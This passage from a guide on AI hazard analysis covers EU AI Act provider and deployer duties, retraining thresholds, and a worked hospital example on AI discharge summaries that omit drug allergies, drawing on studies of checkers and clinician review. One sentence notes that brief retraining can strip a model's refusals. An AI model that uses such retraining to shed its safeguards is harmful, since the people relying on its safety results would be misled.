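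The guidelines help less with the main objection. An authority can use them to assign a purpose to a general product, but they don't make it easier to test that product for every use the purpose now includes. A builder that leaves its office assistant general could have to show that it is accurate enough for hiring, exam marking and credit decisions. Most builders will find it easier to exclude those uses properly, which is the second of Boine and Rolnick's outcomes. That may disappoint customers, but it gives the hazard analyst a product whose use can be described.

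The guidelines also don't address harms outside the list, though other parts of the Act now cover a few of them. Since 2 December 2026, for example, a company may not sell an AI product that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent if this is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the product lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban applies whatever the product's intended purpose. A company that builds a photo editor on someone else's image model therefore has to include this misuse inside its system boundary, even if it intended the editor only for retouching holiday pictures.

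### When a customer becomes the provider

The provider of a high-risk product has most of the legal duties, and another organisation can take over that role without writing any software. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk product that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a product, which stays high-risk
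- changes the intended purpose of a product that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these matters most for general-purpose products. Suppose the office-assistant company has properly excluded recruitment, but a town council pastes 300 applications into the assistant and asks for the best ten. The council would probably become the provider of a high-risk product because it changed the product's purpose. If the company had advertised the assistant for every department, the product would already have been high-risk and the company would have been its provider. Which of them must carry out the hazard analysis can therefore depend on the wording of a sales page.

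Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where these are relevant. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine.

An original provider is exempt if it "clearly specified" that its product was not to become high-risk. The council would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under this article to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to the company, which warned its customers, but it does not help the 300 applicants.

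It is not yet clear how much a customer can change before the change is "substantial". *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says separate guidance is due on that question and on responsibilities along the value chain.

### When a builder becomes a model developer

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a builder that retrains the model becomes the provider of the modified model if the retraining used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original model had systemic risk, the builder takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. Otherwise, its duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

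Few builders will come close to this limit. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the limit is a third of that, or 4 × 10²⁴. Retraining it on 100 million tokens of past job applications would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is some 33,000 times below the limit. The company would need more than three trillion tokens to exceed it. If the model is in the Act's systemic-risk class and the company does not know how much computation the original training took, it can instead use a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

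The test is easy to apply but is a poor guide to safety. A short round of retraining can remove a model's refusals or teach it to prefer the kind of applicant a company hired in the past. The builder would have no new duties as a model developer, even though the original developer's safety results would no longer describe the retrained model. Any retraining is therefore a reason to recheck the assumptions of use in a hazard analysis.

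### What the deployer has to assess

Deployers of high-risk products have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and make sure any input data they control suits the product's purpose. They must also monitor the product and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider. Employers must inform their workers before using such a product on them.

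These duties depend heavily on the builder's instructions. If the builder writes only that "a human should review the output", a recruiter who glances at each ranking for two seconds could claim to have followed the instructions. The builder would do better to specify what the reviewer should look for and how many applications a person can properly review in an hour.

Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk product. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe:

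- the process in which they will use the product, for how long and how often
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they could suffer
- the human oversight, and what happens if a harm occurs, including how people can complain

This is a hazard analysis of the whole deployment, though the Act does not call it one. The town council would have to do it before ranking applicants with a product sold for that purpose. A supermarket chain using the same product to sort ten times as many applications would not, because the duty depends on the kind of organisation. The exemption does not mean that the supermarket's applicants face less risk.

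The 2026 amendments reduce the paperwork. A deployer that has already done a data protection assessment can refer to it or copy in the relevant parts, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire to help deployers. But a data protection assessment may examine how the council stores applications without examining whom the ranking leaves out, so a deployer that relies on copied parts may miss that problem.

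### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 25 to 27 of the Act are among the postponed rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties to inform product builders under Article 53 |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
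| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for high-risk products intended for public authorities that were on the market before the rules applied |

High-risk products already on the market when their rules take effect, except those intended for public authorities, are exempt until their design changes significantly. An office assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. But the company may want to replace the underlying model every few months, and there is a good argument that a new model is a significant change. Planning for the rules from the start would be safer.

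The standards are late too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI came out that month, while the other standards were still under development. Builders who want to start now have to rely on older safety engineering methods.

When enforcement begins, two authorities may each see only part of the problem. The AI Office will supervise the models themselves and most products built by the model's own developer. National authorities will supervise most products that other companies build, including the office assistant. If the assistant fails because a filter was missing, the national authority may need the AI Office to explain what the model's developer had assumed. McDermid and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which AI regulators advise the regulators of particular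 industries.

### A checklist for a product builder

1. **State the purpose.** Write down who will use the product, for what, and which uses it excludes. Ask someone outside the sales team to compare this with the website, the demonstrations and the contract.
2. **Classify the whole product.** Check the assembled product, with all its agents and tools, against the high-risk list, and keep the reasoning.
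3. **Collect the developer's assumptions.** Ask which version it tested, in which languages, and with which filters, instructions and tools. Put a name and a test beside each assumption. If the developer won't answer, design the product as if the assumption were false.
4. **Translate known failures.** Take each weakness that the developer or researchers have reported and use the guidewords to find what it would do to the people this product affects.
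5. **Look for shared faults.** List every safeguard that relies on the same model or the same supplier. At least one safeguard against each serious harm should rely on neither.
6. **Get notice of changes.** Ask for a contract that provides warning before the developer replaces the model, a description of known failure modes, and a person to call about incidents. If the developer refuses, run a fixed set of tests every day to detect a change.
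7. **Pass the conditions on.** Tell deployers what they must do for the product to stay safe, in terms they can check. "A recruiter reads every rejected application before the email goes out" is a usable condition, and "use responsibly" is not.
8. **Name the triggers for a new analysis.** Include a new model version, any retraining, a new tool, a new kind of customer, and evidence that people are using the product for something it excludes.

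## What each boundary leaves out: one example at four widths

Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same AI product to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. A general-purpose model writes a million of these drafts a year. The loss to avoid is a patient being injured or killed by a drug that the hospital knew was dangerous for them. The hazard is that the hospital sends out a summary that omits a drug allergy in the patient's record. A family doctor who relies on that summary might prescribe penicillin to someone who is allergic to it.

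All the figures for these hospitals are invented. Those from named studies are real.

Omission is a realistic hazard for this example. Whoever writes a discharge summary has to find the important facts in a record that is about 80% free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. Lin, Welch and colleagues' *OmitEHR* (2026) counts 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations (statements the record does not support) in that feedback.

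### The model alone: up to 1,000 omissions a year

The developer tests the model on 3,000 patient records and finds no allergies missing from its summaries. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true omission rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. That still allows for up to 1,000 omissions in a million summaries.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It also gave the limits for unfamiliar chatbot requests and failed attacks in earlier sections. If the true omission rate is p, the chance that one test shows no omission is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tests all show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

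(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The result is an upper limit. The model might omit 20 allergies a year or none, but 3,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 900.

The rule of three is a useful check on small pilots. In a ten-week trial at Stanford, 11 hospital physicians used an AI system to write hospital-course summaries, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Stanford University (2026) reported that the summaries were safe and that physicians who used the tool had lower burnout scores. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists omissions in 25 of 100 summaries from the study, with one summary rated as a moderate harm. Under the rule, even if 100 summaries contain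 no severe errors, the rate of severe errors could be as high as 3%, or 30,000 in a million.

The rule works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose one patient in ten has a recorded drug allergy. Only these patients' summaries can omit an allergy, so 3,000 typical records contain about 300 informative tests. If the developer's test patients were unusually healthy and only one in a hundred had an allergy, there would be about 30. The upper bound on the omission rate for patients with allergies would then be about 10% (3/30). The hospitals treat 100,000 such patients a year, so finding no omissions in testing would be consistent with up to about 10,000 a year in use.

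The developer could instead run all 3,000 tests on patients with allergies. If no test found an omission, the upper bound would be 0.1% of 100,000 patients, or 100 omissions. The choice of test patients can therefore change the bound a hundredfold without changing the number of tests.

A clean result also depends on how well the graders looked for omissions. If they notice only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 2,000. Graders also have to agree on what counts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn conversations with patients into clinical notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The largest group, 111 findings from about 47 distinct errors, concerned allergies and medication. One note recorded a prescription but left out the patient's answer to a question about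 allergies. Another recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible.

The reviewers in that study were AI models told to reject any suspected error they reasonably could. When Fox and colleagues gave a reviewer a more lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors, up from 9.3%. A developer that reports "no omissions" should therefore publish its grading instructions too. The scribes had no access to patient records, which many hospitals would provide, so these failure rates may not carry over to the discharge summaries.

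### The product: 200 left after a checker

The product builder adds a checker, a second AI model that compares each draft with the patient's record and flags missing allergies. If the checker catches 80% of the 1,000 omissions, 200 remain.

At this width, the analyst can also examine how the product selects which notes to give the model. If the product retrieves only notes from the current stay, the model never receives a note about an allergy that a nurse recorded six years ago. The developer's tests would not reveal this problem because the developer chose the records used in them.

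A catch rate of 80% is generous for a general-purpose checker. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested AI checkers on pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single error, where guessing would score 0.50. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no text for the checker to verify.

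Checkers did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones. At those rates, a checker would catch 369 of the 1,000 missing allergies and raise about 62,000 false alarms. With roughly 170 false alarms for every omission caught, clinicians would soon learn to ignore the checker.

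The researchers work for Composo, which has its own checker in use. They included that checker in the comparison, and it did little better than chance on omissions.

A missing allergy is easier to prevent than omissions in general, because the builder knows in advance what to look for. The product can copy the allergy list from the hospital's record into the summary without using the model. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a similar change to an AI tool used in hospitals in Taiwan. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Stricter instructions and a nurse's review reduced the risk, but the team still considered it unacceptable, so they displayed the recorded vital signs instead. Copying the allergy list would keep the summary from omitting any allergy on it, but the model could still omit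 one that appears only in free text.

Connecting a model to a reliable source can change its results considerably. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested an AI reviewer on the same 213 prescriptions with and without extra drug information. The reviewer hallucinated on 19.7% of them without the information and on 4.7% with it. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly for patients taking several drugs.

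The benefit may be partial. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports tests of an AI agent on simulated patients. Hallucinations affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases with the basic agent, 43.5% with an added medical module, and 36.0% with the module and tools. Yet all three versions hallucinated at least once in more than 95% of cases. The additions reduced how often hallucinations affected the diagnosis much more than how often they occurred in a case, and testing the model by itself would show neither effect.

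### The deployment: 20 left, or 100

A clinician reads each draft before signing it. If clinicians catch 90% of the 200 remaining omissions, 20 are left. If they come to rely on the tool and catch only half, 100 are left, even though the model and the checker are the same.

Research offers some support for both catch rates. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, an 88% reduction. But many of those errors are visible on the page, and the paper says omissions may be harder to identify.

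Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to find important content missing from AI medical summaries. The clinicians did 75 reviews, half of them with a checker's help. When they worked unaided, they caught 50.4% of the omissions. Complacency is an unlikely explanation for the misses, since they had been told to look for missing content. The lower figure in the example may therefore describe careful readers who have no particular reason to think about allergies. A form that makes the clinician confirm the allergy list would probably help more than a general instruction to review the draft.

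Relying on AI can reduce the catch rate further. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI's advice. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment is good evidence that trust can override expert judgement, but a hospital could not use its rates, because the advice was simulated and was wrong far more often than a good product's would be.

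In the hospitals, errors may be hard to catch because they are rare. After the checker has run, only 1 draft in 5,000 is missing an allergy. A doctor who signs 2,000 summaries a year would see one such draft about every two and a half years, and so get little practice at spotting the error.

There is also evidence against heavy reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's conclusions. This is reassuring for consultations, but with a discharge summary the AI's text is already the draft, so an omission stays in it unless someone adds the missing fact.

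*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the error, but the least experienced one left it in, so experience may also affect whether physicians correct such errors.

The same study found six omissions in the drafts, but when the six physicians wrote up those cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item. The hospitals therefore cannot tell whether 100 omissions a year is worse than before unless they know how often clinicians omit allergies without AI. They also should not assume that AI matches their own staff. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, and reviewers rated the AI versions less complete. Both reviewers fully trusted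 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

Multiplying the two catch rates assumes that clinicians catch the omissions the checker missed as often as they catch any others. But some allergies, such as one mentioned only once in an old letter, are hard for both to find. If clinicians catch 90% of omissions in general but only 70% of those that get past the checker, 60 omissions remain instead of 20.

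The *CARE* trial gives limited support for multiplying the checker's and clinicians' miss rates. The checker flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians found roughly half of the rest, about the same share as when they worked unaided. Together they covered 79.0%, and the clinicians took no longer. But that figure includes every omission the checker flagged, even if the clinician didn't correct it. Bedi and colleagues also assessed the edited summaries with an automated method and found that omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the checker. A hospital should therefore measure how many allergies are missing from signed summaries, rather than how many the checker flags.

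### All deployments: 1,000 from one update

The developer then releases a new version of the model that writes more clearly but omits an allergy from 1 summary in 100. The fault reaches every hospital at once. The checker misses 2,000 of the 10,000 flawed drafts a year. Clinicians catch half of those, so 1,000 get through.

No single hospital is likely to notice quickly. Each one writes 10,000 summaries a year, so its yearly total rises from about one missed allergy to ten, which is still less than one a month. Many would be discovered only after someone prescribed the wrong drug. Across the whole group, missed allergies rise from about 8 a month to more than 80, an increase that is easy to see if someone collects the reports.

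The update causes a common mode failure, McDermid and colleagues' term for systems failing in the same way at the same time, as Ariane 5's two units did. Using another company's model as the checker may help less than expected, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right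 on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

These percentages come from exam questions, so they don't measure how often two models would miss the same allergy, but they make it unsafe to assume that a checker fails independently of the model. If the checker shares some of the updated model's blind spots and catches only 40% of its omissions, 3,000 get through each year instead of 1,000.

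Some harms appear only at this width. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Each firm rejects 75% of applicants in both cases, so an analyst looking at one firm's rejection rate would not see the difference.

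Errors can also spread through the records. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) found that adding artificial AI-written notes to old hospital records changed later AI summaries of those records. Unsupported suggestions about a diagnosis passed into the summaries without affecting standard quality measures. The study did not simulate errors building up over several rounds, but the hospitals clearly face that risk. A summary that omits an allergy becomes part of the patient's record, and another hospital's model may later rely on it.

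Separately, people can combine models that are each safe alone to do something harmful, which an analysis of any one of them would miss.

### The four widths side by side

| Width | Who tends to use it | What it reveals | What it misses | Sign that it is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Developers and researchers who compare models | How often the model's drafts omit an allergy in tests | Which records the product retrieves, and what the checker and clinicians catch | Results change greatly when someone adds a tool or a filter |
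| The product | Product builders | Whether the right records reach the model and the checker works | Whether clinicians act on the checker's flags | The safety argument depends on a human review that nobody has measured |
| The deployment | Hospitals and their safety staff | Reliance, workload, and allergies missing from signed summaries | The same fault in other hospitals | Staff keep finding errors whose cause they cannot fix locally |
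| All deployments together | Regulators, health authorities and groups of customers | Faults that arrive everywhere at once, and rare errors that add up | Local detail, such as a ward where nobody reads the flags | Harm appears in organisations that do not use the product, such as family doctors' practices |

### Which rules bring the missing allergy into scope

Guide 51, the standards bodies' guide to safety, clearly covers this hazard, even when the cause is a tired doctor signing a draft without reading it properly, but it doesn't bind the hospitals.

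The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will cover the hazard from August 2028 if the product counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A product sold only as a writing aid might fall outside those rules, even though leaving out an allergy would be just as dangerous.

The rules for model developers are less likely to cover this hazard. It could appear on the long list of risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires, but the developer would probably then drop it because weaker models make the same mistake, as with the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose. If a patient died, the duty to report serious incidents might bring the hazard back to the developer's attention.

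The capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not cover the missing allergy, because a model does not need advanced abilities to leave out a line. California's SB 53 would not cover it either, because it is not one of the kinds of incident the law lists.

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to count missing allergies across all hundred hospitals after an update. The hospitals could arrange this themselves by reporting omissions to one place and asking the product builder to do the same.

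### When to stop widening

Each wider boundary in this example revealed something important, but the widest one is not always the best choice.

One reason is that an automated check costs much less than clinician review. The reviews in the *CARE* study took about 11 minutes each, and at that pace clinicians would need about 190,000 hours to review a million summaries. Lin and colleagues report that *OmitEHR*, a checker that learned from old summaries which facts clinicians usually include, costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, or $30,000 to $130,000 for a million. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the checker's top ten suggestions per summary. So money spent on the product may prevent more harm than the same money spent on studying every ward.

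Estimates for wider boundaries are also less precise. If the checker catches between 60% and 90% of omissions and clinicians catch between 50% and 90% of the rest, between 10 and 200 of the original 1,000 could remain. Adding the family doctor, the pharmacist and the patient would widen the range further. At some point, the total is less useful than knowing which step fails most often.

Very wide boundaries also produce vague hazards. An analyst who examines "AI in healthcare" might write that doctors could lose the habit of asking about allergies. This may be true, but hospitals can't do much about it until someone specifies which doctors are at risk, in what work, and who could change it.

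Some hazards are also beyond the control of everyone in the analysis. For example, a family doctor's software might hide the part of the letter that lists allergies. STPA draws the system boundary around what someone can control, so the software falls outside it because the hospitals cannot redesign it. But they can still put the allergy in the first line of the letter.

An analyst can reasonably stop widening the boundary when a wider one would no longer change what anyone does. For allergies on the hospital's list, the product boundary is wide enough, because the builder can copy them into every summary. The update needs the widest boundary, because the developer can give notice of it, each hospital can delay it, and the group can pool its reports.

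### What should reopen the boundary

A new tool is one reason to reexamine the boundary. Suppose the builder lets the product edit the hospital's allergy list as well as read it. If the product deletes an entry by mistake, the error affects every later prescription, not just the people who read a single letter. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* argues that an AI summary that can change an allergy entry needs grounding in the source record and a clinician's explicit approval. The analysis now has to include everyone who relies on the list.

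Any change to the model or product should also reopen it, including retraining, a new version or a change to the checker. The hospitals may not hear about these changes. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested. A hospital can protect itself by regularly running a fixed set of records through the product and examining the drafts before they reach the checker. The faulty update omits an allergy from 1 in 100 of all summaries, or 1 in 10 of those for patients with allergies. Running 30 test records of patients with allergies would have about a 96% chance of exposing the fault (1 − 0.9³⁰), and a hospital could do this overnight.

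A new kind of user can undermine an analysis even if the software stays the same. If the hospitals start sending summaries directly to care homes, a care assistant who has never met the patient may read a blank allergy section as "no allergies".

After an incident, the team should fix the immediate fault and recalculate its estimates. If the developer had found one omission in its 3,000 tests instead of none, the 95% upper bound would have risen from about 1,000 a year to about 1,600. A near miss at another hospital is also a reason to recalculate, because the same product may soon fail in the same way elsewhere.

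The remaining trigger is a failed assumption of use. The assumptions here include that the checker catches 80% of omissions and that clinicians catch at least half of the rest. Bedi and colleagues warn that their checker's guarantees hold only if the data used to set it up resemble the data it meets in use, so a hospital with different records has to set it up again. Clinicians' catch rate also needs testing, for example by removing the allergy from 20 practice drafts and asking staff to review them as usual. If staff notice only four of the omissions, the estimate of 100 missed allergies a year should rise to about 160, and the hospital has a reason to change its review process before a patient is harmed.
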